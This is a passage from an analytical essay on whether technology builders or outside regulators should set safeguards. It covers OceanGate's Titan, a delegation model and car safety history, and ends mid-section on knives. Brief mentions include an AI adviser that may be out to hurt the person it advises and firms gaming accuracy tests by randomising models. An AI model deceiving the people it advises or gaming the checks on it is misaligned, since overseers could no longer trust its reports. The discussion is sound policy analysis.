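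Insiders can have evidence of a danger and still not recognise it, because they want to believe the technology is safe. After Rush dived alone to 3,939 metres in December 2018, OceanGate announced that the dive had completely validated its engineering. The pilot found the crack less than six months later. NASA's managers had reasoned in the same way about the shuttle's rubber rings, treating each safe return as evidence of a safety margin. Someone who badly wants a hull to be sound can interpret doubtful data favourably and part with the engineers who disagree, without ever consciously deciding to risk anyone's life. By 2023 OceanGate was an insider in that it owned the hull and the data, but it no longer had a senior engineer to interpret them.

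### What keeps insiders careful

Firms still have their own reasons to take care, including their reputation. Ethyl stopped selling leaded petrol in 1925 after reports of its workers' deaths, although no law required it to. Concern for reputation works best against hazards that injure people quickly and that the public can trace to one maker, such as a battery that catches fire. It did little about lead in the air, because nobody could tell whose petrol had poisoned them. It can also lead firms to hide dangers from customers, who then cannot punish them. OceanGate hid the crack largely to protect its public image.

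Liability works where victims can prove who hurt them and the firm can afford to pay. If the firm in the worked example risked causing $500 million of harm instead of $100 billion, it would have to pay for all of it, so it would have reason to buy any safeguard worth its price. Liability was a much weaker threat to OceanGate. A customs declaration valued the *Titan* and its launch equipment at about $4.2 million, and customers had to sign liability waivers after they had paid and travelled to the port. The US Coast Guard did not refer OceanGate for civil penalties because the company had ceased operating, but it would have recommended that prosecutors consider a criminal case against Rush if he had survived.

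Professional ethics did better. The director of engineering's refusal in 2019 forced Rush to schedule more test dives, and the pilot found the crack while preparing for one of them. If the director had given way, Rush might well have taken customers to the *Titanic* in a cracked hull that summer. A University of Washington laboratory had already withdrawn from the project over unproven materials, and more than 20 submersible professionals had signed a letter urging Rush to follow established practice, but only the director's refusal stopped him, at least for a season. Ethics are a good safeguard when the profession already recognises the danger and the work cannot proceed without a professional's approval, but a poor one when the firm can leave the post empty or the profession itself is mistaken. Kehoe's profession, for example, made him president of the American Academy of Occupational Medicine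 and gave him many of its honours.

The last reason insiders might take care is that they may be in danger themselves. Rush dived in the *Titan* many times, and it is hard to believe he boarded it on 18 June expecting it to fail. Personal exposure strongly deters someone who understands a risk and would otherwise leave others to bear it, and it probably works best for familiar, immediate dangers such as an unguarded blade. But it cannot correct a false belief that something is safe, and it may even make that belief more convincing, because passengers are reassured when they see the builder climb in first.

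Sharing the risk also does little to restrain insiders when the harm is spread across many people. The lead industry's executives breathed the same air as everyone else, but each of them bore a tiny share of the damage and received a much larger share of the profit. Insiders would have more reason to hold back if a disaster could kill them too. Even then, someone who stands to make a fortune might knowingly accept a 1% risk of death, though the same accident would also kill bystanders who had no fortune to gain.

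## When does better knowledge outweigh a conflict of interest?

Economists treat this as a problem of delegation, in which a principal has the power to decide and an agent knows more but wants something different. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the classic version to Holmström in 1977. The principal can use the agent's knowledge only by giving the agent discretion, which the agent will use partly for its own ends. For safeguards, the regulator is the principal and the builder of the technology is the agent. A small model shows how strong the builder's conflict of interest must be to outweigh its better knowledge.

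In a simple model, the hazard t is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the right safeguard equals t. Any other safeguard causes a loss equal to the square of the error. One that is too weak lets people get hurt, and one that is too strong wastes money or delays something useful. The builder sees t but prefers a safeguard of t − b, where b measures the conflict of interest, which could come from harm that the firm would never pay for. The regulator knows b but not t. If b is 0.2 and the hazard is 0.6, the builder would choose 0.4, for a loss of 0.04. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) uses the same example, except that the expert there wants a higher number than the decision-maker does. Because the scale is artificial, the results can be used to rank arrangements but not to predict accidents.

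### Four ways to set the safeguard

The regulator could ignore the builder and impose one fixed standard. The best choice is 1/2, the average hazard, and the expected loss is the variance of t, which is 1/12.

The regulator could instead let the builder choose. The builder picks t − b, so the error is always b and the loss is b². For the mildest hazards, the safeguard is below zero, as if the builder had removed some existing protection.

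A regulator that keeps the decision can still ask the builder how bad the hazard is, even if it cannot check the answer, but it won't learn the exact level. If the regulator believed exact answers, the builder would understate the true hazard t by its bias b, reporting t − b to get the safeguard it wanted. If the regulator corrected by adding b, the builder would subtract more. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that such an expert in effect reports only which of several bands the truth lies in.

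When b is 0.1, the builder reports whether the hazard is below or above 0.7, and the regulator sets the safeguard at the middle of the reported band, 0.35 or 0.85. A builder whose hazard is exactly 0.7 wants a safeguard of 0.6, halfway between these, so it has no preference. Builders with milder hazards prefer 0.35 and those with worse ones prefer 0.85, so all report truthfully. A report of high hazard is fairly precise because it goes against the builder's interest, but a report of low hazard covers 70% of the range.

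In general, each band is 4b narrower than the one below it, so N bands fit only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. The loss from each band is the cube of its width divided by 12, so the total loss is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3, where N is the largest number of bands that fits. Once b reaches 0.25, only one band fits and the regulator learns nothing.

The last arrangement is a legal minimum, m, with free choice above it. The builder picks t − b if that is higher than m, and otherwise picks m. The expected loss is m³/3 + b³/3 + b²(1 − m − b). The first two terms cover hazards below m + b, where the minimum binds, and the last term covers the rest. The loss is smallest when m equals b. The minimum then binds for hazards from 0 to 2b, which average b, so it is right on average where it binds. Setting m = b gives an expected loss of b² − (4/3)b³, for b up to 1/2.

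| Arrangement | Expected loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed standard of 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Free choice by the builder | b² | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Unverifiable advice | 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3 | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Free choice above a minimum of b | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

### How much conflict is too much?

Free choice beats the fixed standard until b reaches about 0.29. At that point every safeguard is too weak by more than a quarter of the whole scale, so even a badly biased expert can do better than a rule made in ignorance. (If safeguards cannot go below zero, free choice does a little better and the limit is about 0.33.)

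The limit depends on how much the regulator knows. A regulator that already knew the hazard lay between 0.4 and 0.6 could set a standard of 0.5 and do better than the builder whenever b was above 0.06. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded more generally that a principal should delegate as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's own uncertainty.

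In this model, merely consulting industry is a poor compromise. Whenever the builder's advice would be at all informative, the regulator does better by letting the builder decide than by listening to the advice and deciding itself. The builder fears that the regulator will use the information against it, so it gives vague advice, which leads to a worse decision than the builder's bias would.

Setting a minimum and letting the builder choose anything above it does better than the other three arrangements for any b between 0 and 1/2. The minimum makes little difference when b is 0.1, because a builder with so small a conflict chooses well anyway, but when b is 0.3 it cuts the loss from free choice by 40%. Holmström proved that no other set of permitted choices would do better in this setting. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) extended the analysis to other settings, including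 the regulation of a monopolist, and found that a continuous range of permitted choices is best when the two parties' preferences are close enough. If their disagreement is large, the best rule may leave a gap in the permitted choices, as *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) found. A regulator might, for example, offer a light safety regime and a strict one, with nothing in between.

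These results assume that the regulator cannot use financial incentives. A fine or liability rule that made weak safeguards expensive for the firm would reduce b directly, but its effect would be limited by how much the firm could pay.

The regulator can also get its own estimate of the hazard. If it sets the safeguard equal to an unbiased estimate, the expected loss is the variance of the estimate's error. The estimate therefore does better than letting the builder choose freely whenever that variance is below b², so inspectors can know less than the builder as long as their typical error is smaller than the builder's bias. To do better than a well-chosen minimum, the estimate must be more accurate, with a typical error below about 0.17 instead of 0.2 when b is 0.2. The regulator can combine the two by using its estimate to decide how high to set the minimum.

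### Proof, complexity and promises

Advice becomes much more useful when the builder can prove it. Suppose every builder can prove that its hazard is no worse than it really is. The builder with the safest product will do so, to avoid being grouped with the others. The next safest then has the same reason to offer proof, and so on, until the regulator can treat silence as a sign of the worst hazard. Sobel's slides give the mirror image of this result, in which the expert reveals everything. Being able to prove that a hazard is at least a certain size changes little, because no builder wants to prove that. This favours putting the burden of proof on the seller, as the New York doctor wanted for leaded petrol, over Kehoe's rule, under which Ethyl lost nothing by staying ignorant.

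Much of what AI companies tell regulators is hard to check. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares these companies to banks that game stress tests, and warns that they may have considerable leeway to manipulate the information they share. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the evidence cited in public comments to AI regulators. Industry commenters mostly cited websites, and they cited significantly less evidence of every type than other groups, except for poorly informed individuals. The study attributed the risk of capture to a small set of organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, rather than to industry as a whole.

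The model also makes bias too easy to correct, because a regulator that learned the builder's favourite safeguard could just add b. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies decisions with many possible actions, where learning what one action does reveals only a little about the others. The expert can then recommend its own favourite, and a rational decision-maker who knows about the bias may still accept it because any alternative is risky. Under some conditions, the result is exactly what the expert would have chosen with full authority. In the worked model's terms, the loss would be b². That is a smaller loss than vague advice produces in a simple setting, but the regulator's final say would do nothing to restrain the builder. An official who has to approve the design of a reactor or an AI model may often be in this position.

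A minimum works only if the regulator accepts whatever the builder chooses above it. When b is 0.2, a builder that chooses 0.5 reveals that the hazard is 0.7, and the regulator will be tempted to order a safeguard of 0.7. Builders who expect this will choose differently, and their choices will become as uninformative as their advice. In *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) asked what a principal can do if it can rule out some options in advance but cannot promise to accept the agent's recommendation. By their formula, a regulator facing a b of 0.2 should allow only two safeguards, 0.29 and 0.71. The builder would recommend the weaker one for hazards below 0.7 and the stronger one for the rest, and the regulator would have no reason to overrule it. Limiting its own options in this way reduces the regulator's expected loss to about 0.039, from 0.061 when it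 can choose any safeguard after hearing the advice.

Dessein found that a principal who delegates a decision but keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates without a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Much depends on what happens after a refusal. Mylovanov (2004) proved that a principal who can choose that default in advance can use a veto to get any result that a workable delegation scheme could produce. This result requires that the principal have almost no other control over the agent's decision.

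### Catastrophes

Under squared error, a safeguard that is too weak is no worse than one that is too strong by the same amount. This is reasonable for many products but not for a technology that could kill thousands of people. Suppose a safeguard that is too weak is 100 times as bad as one that is equally far above the right level. The best fixed standard then rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and letting the builder choose freely is better than that standard only if b is below about 0.05. The best minimum rises from b to 10b. Once b reaches about 0.09, the minimum is as high as the fixed standard and the builder has no discretion. A conflict of interest that would be harmless for the maker of a kitchen appliance can therefore justify taking the decision away from the builder of a far more dangerous technology.

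An expected loss understates the problem if the harm is irreversible. It averages good and bad outcomes, but a society that suffers an irreversible disaster may not get the later successes that are supposed to balance it. *Resourced Authority* (2026) designs a market-like mechanism for deciding who may operate AI agents, but it excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm from that mechanism and leaves such harm to a fixed safety limit imposed from outside.

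### Unknown motives and rivalry

Regulators rarely know b. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The average loss under free choice is then 0.050, compared with 0.040 if b were always 0.2, because squaring gives extra weight to the builder with the larger b. The best single minimum, about 0.22, reduces the average loss to 0.033. If the regulator could tell the two builders apart and set a minimum for each, the average loss would be 0.031, so not knowing b adds very little to the loss once a minimum is in place. This is a strong practical argument for a minimum, since nobody has to prove that a particular firm is acting in bad faith. *Friend or Foe* (2025) studies a harsher case, in which an AI adviser is either fully aligned with the person it advises or out to hurt them, and explores ways to bound the possible damage by limiting the adviser's information and discretion.

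Competition can raise b. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moves a company forward 1 step per round, and unsafe development moves it 1.5. Unsafe development has the higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does, and its downside comes only later, as the company builds up risk. If such a race raised b from 0.1 to 0.3, the loss from free choice would rise from 0.010 to 0.090. A minimum still set for b = 0.1 would limit the loss to 0.063. The loss might be smaller in practice, because a minimum that binds every firm also removes some of the pressure that raised b.

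Rivals may have a selfish reason to slow down if a disaster would ruin them all. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop a technology. Once the leader gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk reduces their conflict of interest but doesn't eliminate it, because the firms count only their own losses.

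### Hazards that nobody understands

The model assumes that the builder knows the hazard perfectly, which makes the case for leaving the choice to insiders look stronger than it is. If the builder can only estimate the hazard, the expected loss from free choice is b² plus the variance of the builder's error. When the builder's knowledge removes only half of the original uncertainty, free choice beats the fixed standard only if b is below about 0.20. A builder that knows nothing picks 1/2 − b every time, which is worse than the fixed standard however small the conflict. OceanGate, without a senior engineer, may have been close to that position by 2023.

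*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a developer that learns privately about a new technology's harms and benefits as it works. The regulator does not know what the developer might discover, so the paper looks for the rule with the best worst-case result. That rule leaves research untaxed up to a hard limit and then stops it, whatever the developer believes by then. Before the limit, the developer can respond freely to what it learns. Without a hard limit, a developer might become slightly more optimistic at each stage, always just enough to continue, and the resulting losses have no upper bound. If the regulator also learns, it can adjust the limit over time, which makes expertise inside the regulator valuable.

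Limits can also discourage the builder from doing research, which is expensive and worth less if the builder cannot act on the results. In the worked model, a builder with free choice gains 0.083, by its own reckoning, from discovering t. Under a fixed standard it gains nothing. With a minimum of b, it gains 0.062 when b is 0.2, but only 0.021 when b is 0.3. Ball and Gao found that when the bias is small, the principal should also forbid the choices closest to what the agent would pick if it had learned nothing. A builder that had not tested its product would then have to accept a safeguard it disliked, so it would have more reason to test. They also found that, for some research costs, a slightly biased agent serves the principal better than an unbiased one, because the principal loses less by penalising ignorance.

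### Minimum standards for AI

Recent models of AI rules support giving insiders discretion under certain conditions, but show that a minimum standard can fail if the regulator puts it in the wrong place. *Delegation Rights* (2026) considers an AI agent that acts for a user on someone else's platform, such as an online shop. If the platform controls access, it can squeeze the agent's provider, who then invests too little. If the user controls access, the provider neglects risks to the platform and to third parties. As a compromise, the paper proposes giving the user control only if the agent meets a risk standard that others can verify. In simulations with assumed values, this restored much of the incentive to invest and kept the remaining risk within a limit.

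Several firms may share responsibility for one AI product. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. A weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no minimum at all. For example, the first company might cut its own safety spending because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. The worked model has only one builder, so it leaves out this danger.

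A minimum also needs a test that firms cannot game. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) found that firms can game some attractive requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the group a system serves worst, by randomising. Suppose the law requires 75% accuracy for every group. One model is right 60% of the time for women and 100% for men, and another is the reverse. Both fail, but a firm that switched between them at random would average 80% for each group and pass. A regulator can replace such a requirement with one that firms cannot game this way, or tighten it so that mixtures of failing models fail too, though the tighter rule would also reject some systems that deserve to pass.

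## What does the history of car safety show?

American car safety rules come close to the arrangement that did best in the worked model, a legal minimum with free choice above it. In 1960, 28,183 people died in American cars and light trucks, in 662 billion miles of driving. In 2012, 21,696 died in 2,653 billion miles. The death rate per mile fell by 81% (Kahane 2015, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*).

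People disagree about whether carmakers or outsiders deserve the credit for safer cars. LegalReader's *Gratitude for Great Contributions to Humanity* (2025) says Americans should first thank Ralph Nader, the lawyer who campaigned against the industry in the 1960s. *Towards guardrails, not guidelines*, by Imbue, itself an AI company, uses the history of cars to argue that AI is too important to leave to its creators. But the essay concedes that carmakers produced some of the most significant safety breakthroughs. It also describes a British law of 1865, promoted by the railway and carriage lobbies, that required a man with a red flag to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle. Someone could use both facts to argue for leaving safety to the industry.

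### From invention to universal use

Insiders developed most of the important safeguards. Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had designed ejector seats for the aircraft maker Saab, developed the modern three-point belt at Volvo, which began fitting it in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free. Some American carmakers had offered lap belts as an option since 1956, but few people used them, and Kahane estimates that they saved only 115 lives in 1960.

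In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Nader argued that carmakers were leaving known safety measures out of their cars while spending heavily on styling. His best-known target was the Chevrolet Corvair, which he said tended to go out of control. Its maker, General Motors, hired private detectives to investigate him, and the company's president apologised at a Senate hearing in March 1966. That September, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act gave the federal government power to set safety standards for every new car. Nader was right about the unused measures but probably wrong about the Corvair, since federal tests in the early 1970s found that it handled no worse than comparable cars.

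The act required officials to base their first standards on existing ones, so they started from measures engineers had already worked out. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, notes that state laws were the first to require seat belts. The federal standards took effect in 1968 and applied to every carmaker.

| Safeguard | Who developed it | How it became universal in new American cars |
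|---|---|---|
| Three-point belt | Bohlin at Volvo, 1959 | Federal standards from 1968 onwards |
| Collapsible steering column | GM and other makers, 1967 models | Federal standard, 1968 |
| Frontal airbag | Independent inventors, suppliers and carmakers, from the 1950s | Act of Congress, 1991 |
| Electronic stability control, which brakes single wheels to stop a skid | Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, 1995 | Federal standard, complete by the 2012 models |
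| Automatic emergency braking | Makers and their suppliers | Makers' joint pledge, 2016, followed by a federal standard |

Emergency braking is the industry's best example. Twenty makers promised the regulator and an insurers' research institute in 2016 that they would fit it to nearly all their cars, and they kept the promise. The federal standard of 2024 asked for better performance, and the regulator has since moved to give makers two more years to comply, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets the standards.)

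The airbag took much longer. In 1969 the regulator first proposed protection that would work even for people not wearing seat belts, which most people did not wear. For a time it let makers instead fit a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device so much that in 1974 Congress banned the regulator from requiring it. The government dropped its plan to require automatic protection, revived it in 1977 and rescinded it in 1981. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily because it had not explained why it did not just require airbags. The Court called the industry's long campaign "the regulatory equivalent of war". Makers were able to build airbags, as GM had sold about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s.

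In 1984 the government issued a new rule that would lapse if enough states required people to wear seat belts. This gave carmakers a reason to lobby for belt laws, and most states passed one. Belt use rose from less than 15% in 1983 to over 80% by 2007. Kahane found that the risk of death in the average vehicle fell abruptly only once in half a century, between 1984 and 1988, when millions of people began to use belts that had been in their cars for years. The belt laws, which regulated users as most knife laws do, made Bohlin's invention fully effective.

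Outside regulators also made a deadly mistake with airbags. The federal crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, which pushed makers towards powerful airbags. By 2008 airbags had killed more than 290 people, many of them children, in crashes they should have survived. Most of the deaths were in cars built before regulators relaxed the test in the late 1990s. Makers had warned of the danger to children in the 1970s. Airbags have still saved far more people than they killed, but a regulator that had listened more closely to the engineers might have prevented most of those deaths.

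### Who checks that a car complies?

Under self-certification, an American carmaker labels its cars as meeting the public safety standards and can sell a new model without approval from the regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA buys and tests some cars afterwards, and it can order a recall if a car breaks a standard or has a dangerous defect. The regulator therefore decides how much safety to require, while the carmaker does most of the checking.

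In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of car before it can be sold. An approved laboratory tests sample vehicles or watches the maker test them, and approval in one country allows sale throughout the EU. This is an outside check, but the maker usually chooses and pays the laboratory, and national authorities may not want to burden their own country's industry. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

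The two systems differ less in practice than their descriptions suggest. Both depend on tests that makers know in advance, and both need checks on cars in use. American self-certification also works only if carmakers fear recalls, since, unlike aircraft makers, they don't need a federal safety certificate before they can sell a new design.

### How many lives did the standards save?

Kahane, who worked for NHTSA, started from real deaths and estimated how many more people would have died in older cars. In his example, 1,000 drivers die in head-on crashes with other vehicles, in cars with 1960 technology. Collapsible steering columns would cut those deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Three-point belts would cut the remainder by 42%, to 510, and airbags would cut that by 25.3%, to 381. So if 381 belted drivers died in such crashes in 1999 cars with all three safeguards, 1,000 would have died without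 them. Kahane took the percentages from the agency's crash studies, applied them to every recorded death, and estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for more than 330,000 of these, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*.

Vehicle technology explains only about half of the improvement. By Kahane's reckoning it cut the risk of death by 56% between 1960 and 2012, while everything else together, including better roads, faster ambulances and fewer young drivers, cut it by 57%. (Multiplying the 44% and 43% that remain gives 19% of the original risk, hence the fall of 81%.)

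Technology can also save lives without any rule. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, extended the count to 2019 and tried to separate the carmakers' contribution from the regulator's. They estimated that safety technology had saved more than 860,000 lives since 1968 and credited 552,174 of these, or 64%, to federal standards. In 1968, carmakers' voluntary measures accounted for 669 of the 812 lives saved. By 2019, federal standards accounted for 69% of the roughly 40,000 lives saved that year.

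The split depends on Simons and colleagues' debatable assumption that, without a standard, the share of cars with a device would have stayed where it was just before the government proposed to require it. If 30% of cars had the device then and all cars have it later, the makers get 30% of the credit and the standard gets 70%. But some makers would have kept adding the device anyway. The share of new cars with stability control rose from 12.5% in 2004 to 20.2% in 2007, and the share of new light trucks with it rose from 16.8% to 49.4%, well before every vehicle had to have it. The method probably gives the regulator too much credit in such cases.

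But some of what it counts as voluntary was a response to outside pressure. The government has published crash ratings since the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began its own crash tests in 1995 to encourage designs that exceeded federal standards. When a carmaker strengthened a car to earn a better rating, the change was voluntary only in that no law required it.

A regulator also has a conflict of interest when it counts the lives it has saved. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credited the agency's standards with saving all 860,000 lives, although its own researchers had credited them with less than two-thirds. The standards can be justified without this exaggeration. Simons and colleagues put the cost of the safety equipment over 52 years, including the extra fuel, at about $1 trillion and its benefits at $17.3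 trillion. Even a quarter of those benefits would be about four times the cost. The equipment they attributed to the standards produced about $19 of benefit for each dollar it cost, compared with about $14 for the equipment that carmakers chose to add themselves.

### Peltzman's objection

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that federal car safety standards had saved no lives on balance. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices the standards required, but he found no such benefit in the total number of deaths. He argued that people drive less carefully when they feel safer. Crashes would then be more frequent but less harmful to the people inside the car, and some of the danger would shift to pedestrians. If he was right, an outside regulator can understand a technology well and still misjudge how people will respond to it.

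Critics soon attacked Peltzman's statistics. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations and found them too unstable to predict what would have happened without regulation. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles and linked the standards to far fewer deaths inside cars. It also linked them to somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, the opposite of what Peltzman's theory predicts. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. But Chirinko and Harper (1992), in *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down*, found an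 offset large enough to weaken the effect of regulation, though they could not measure it precisely.

One of the better tests of seat belt laws compares states that passed them at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They looked only at changes in belt use caused by the laws, because people may also buckle up more when the roads are dangerous, which can make a simple comparison of belt use and deaths misleading. Higher belt use reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, which would have risen if belts had made drivers reckless. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536.

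Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, go further and argue that crash records cannot show how well a safety device works. The records leave out every trip that ended safely, and careful drivers are more likely to wear belts. This is a serious problem for Kahane's method, which starts from people who died. Maheshri and Winston have more confidence in comparisons between whole states, though researchers can answer fewer questions with them. By that standard, Cohen and Einav's lower figure deserves more trust than the government's. Maheshri and Winston also point out that the death rate fell by about 3% a year from 1920 to 2010, so the decline began more than 40 years before federal regulation.

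Peltzman now calls his paper "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, though he stands by the idea that people respond to regulation. The evidence since 1975 suggests that drivers offset part of the benefit of some devices, but rarely all of it. The standards probably saved hundreds of thousands of lives, though fewer than the official count.

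### Three companies that withheld what they knew

Safety standards and estimates of lives saved cover hazards the regulator knows about. Carmakers have also kept some hazards secret, and outsiders uncovered them in different ways.

GM sold cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. This cut the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. Engineers knew by 2005 that the cars could stall, but the company treated this as an inconvenience to customers, not a danger. In 2006 the engineer in charge of the switch approved a stronger part without changing the part number, so colleagues who investigated the crashes could not see why newer cars did better. In 2013 an engineer working for a dead driver's family took apart an old switch and a new one and found the difference. GM began its recall in February 2014 and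 eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars for the fault. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

GM later admitted that, starting in the spring of 2012, it had failed to tell the regulator about the defect, and it paid $900 million to settle the criminal case. For much of the previous decade, though, the company itself did not understand the problem, because the people who held different pieces of the evidence had not put them together. The regulator also missed the problem: in 2007 it received a state trooper's report that linked the switch to airbags that had failed to inflate, but did not open a formal investigation.

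Volkswagen committed fraud by fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. American and European authorities had both approved the cars' emissions before sale without detecting the fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure exhaust on ordinary roads. They found one Volkswagen emitting 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. California's regulator pressed the company for an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using the software. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

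Buyers had no reason to complain, since the cars drove well and the fumes harmed other people. Neither customers nor a predictable test will catch this kind of harm, so someone has to measure it in ordinary use. The university researchers had equipment and no stake in the result, but the manufacturer confessed because the regulator could refuse to approve the next year's models.

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by GM, withheld from regulators the fact that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit the woman and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise staff showed officials a video the next day, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and they didn't mention the dragging. The company also left it out of a written report to NHTSA.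 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi business that December.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. With an ordinary car, investigators can examine the wreck and question the driver. In this crash, the best evidence of what the car did was in Cruise's recordings, so the state had to rely on the company to hand them over in full.

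### Rules for driverless cars in 2026

American regulators are now proposing to remove requirements that make little sense without a human driver. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to let driverless cars do without a brake pedal while keeping the existing limits on stopping distance, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Passengers might interfere with the car by pressing the pedal. An earlier NHTSA proposal would drop the requirements for windscreen wipers and defrosters in such cars. The agency's head said it would "absolutely" consider ending the requirement for steering wheels, Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports.

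Rules on how the cars should drive are further behind. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA promises standards for driving performance, which officials are still developing. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes this work as a response to road mishaps. In July the government told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. Until the standards exist, companies largely decide what counts as safe driving, subject to state permits and federal recalls.

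NHTSA had proposed a voluntary alternative, in which companies would report and publish more about their cars and accept an independent assessor in return for possible exemptions from the standards. The agency withdrew the plan in June because few companies were likely to join. A carmakers' association said that the burden of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants, while the National Safety Council, a non-profit group, wanted the programme to be compulsory. A voluntary scheme cannot close an information gap if companies gain more by staying out. In September the government announced a national strategy for automated vehicles (Guthrie, 2026, *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*). Maheshri and Winston warn against the opposite mistake, in which officials rely on inflated estimates and require new automated features too early.

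### How far the comparison goes

The history of cars supports a division of labour. Carmakers were better at inventing safeguards, and public bodies were better at making every firm adopt them. Independent investigators found several hazards that firms had missed or hidden. Outsiders could do this partly because crashes are frequent and easy to count, and police, hospitals and insurers can record deaths without the makers' permission. Wittasek's *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning* (2026) reports that crashes killed 39,254 people on American roads in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the total fell to an estimated 36,640 the following year.

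Each crash also does limited harm, so society can survive its mistakes and correct them. Regulators changed the test after the early airbag deaths, but such learning is slow. Kahane's 2004 count left out stability control because too few cars with it had been on the road long enough, and about 13% of vehicles still had no airbags in 2010, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Driver Warning Technologies and Partial Vehicle Automation* (2021).

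Some harms from AI, like car crashes, happen often enough to study. Banks and police can count cases of fraud with cloned voices, so outsiders could learn which safeguards work without seeing inside the companies. A single catastrophe that killed millions would leave no such series of smaller accidents to study. A regulator would have to judge the danger beforehand, using evidence held mostly by the companies. California's officials were in that position when they had to ask Cruise for its video.

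AI companies have at least acknowledged more openly than carmakers did that a danger exists. Wittasek found no company in the older industries he studied that began by warning the public about its own product. In May 2023, however, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But a general warning is much less useful to an official than 40 years of crash records.

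## What do rules on knives show?

Carmakers knew more than anyone else about how their cars behaved in a crash, but knife makers, who know a lot about steel, know less about stabbings than a trauma surgeon or a detective does. A kitchen knife is also about as simple as a dangerous product can be. Everyone understands what it does, people use it for many harmless jobs, and whether it is a weapon depends on the person holding it.

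The insiders' case is weak for knives. In the worked model, a regulator gains by leaving the safeguard to the builder only if the builder can see the hazard, and a cutler cannot see what a customer intends. But the case for regulating the cutler looks just as weak, because a rule about the product would inconvenience millions of cooks to obstruct a few attackers, who could find another blade in any kitchen. On this view, the law should punish people who carry or use knives to hurt others, and leave the makers alone. British law started close to this position and has moved steadily away from it.

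### From the carrier to the seller

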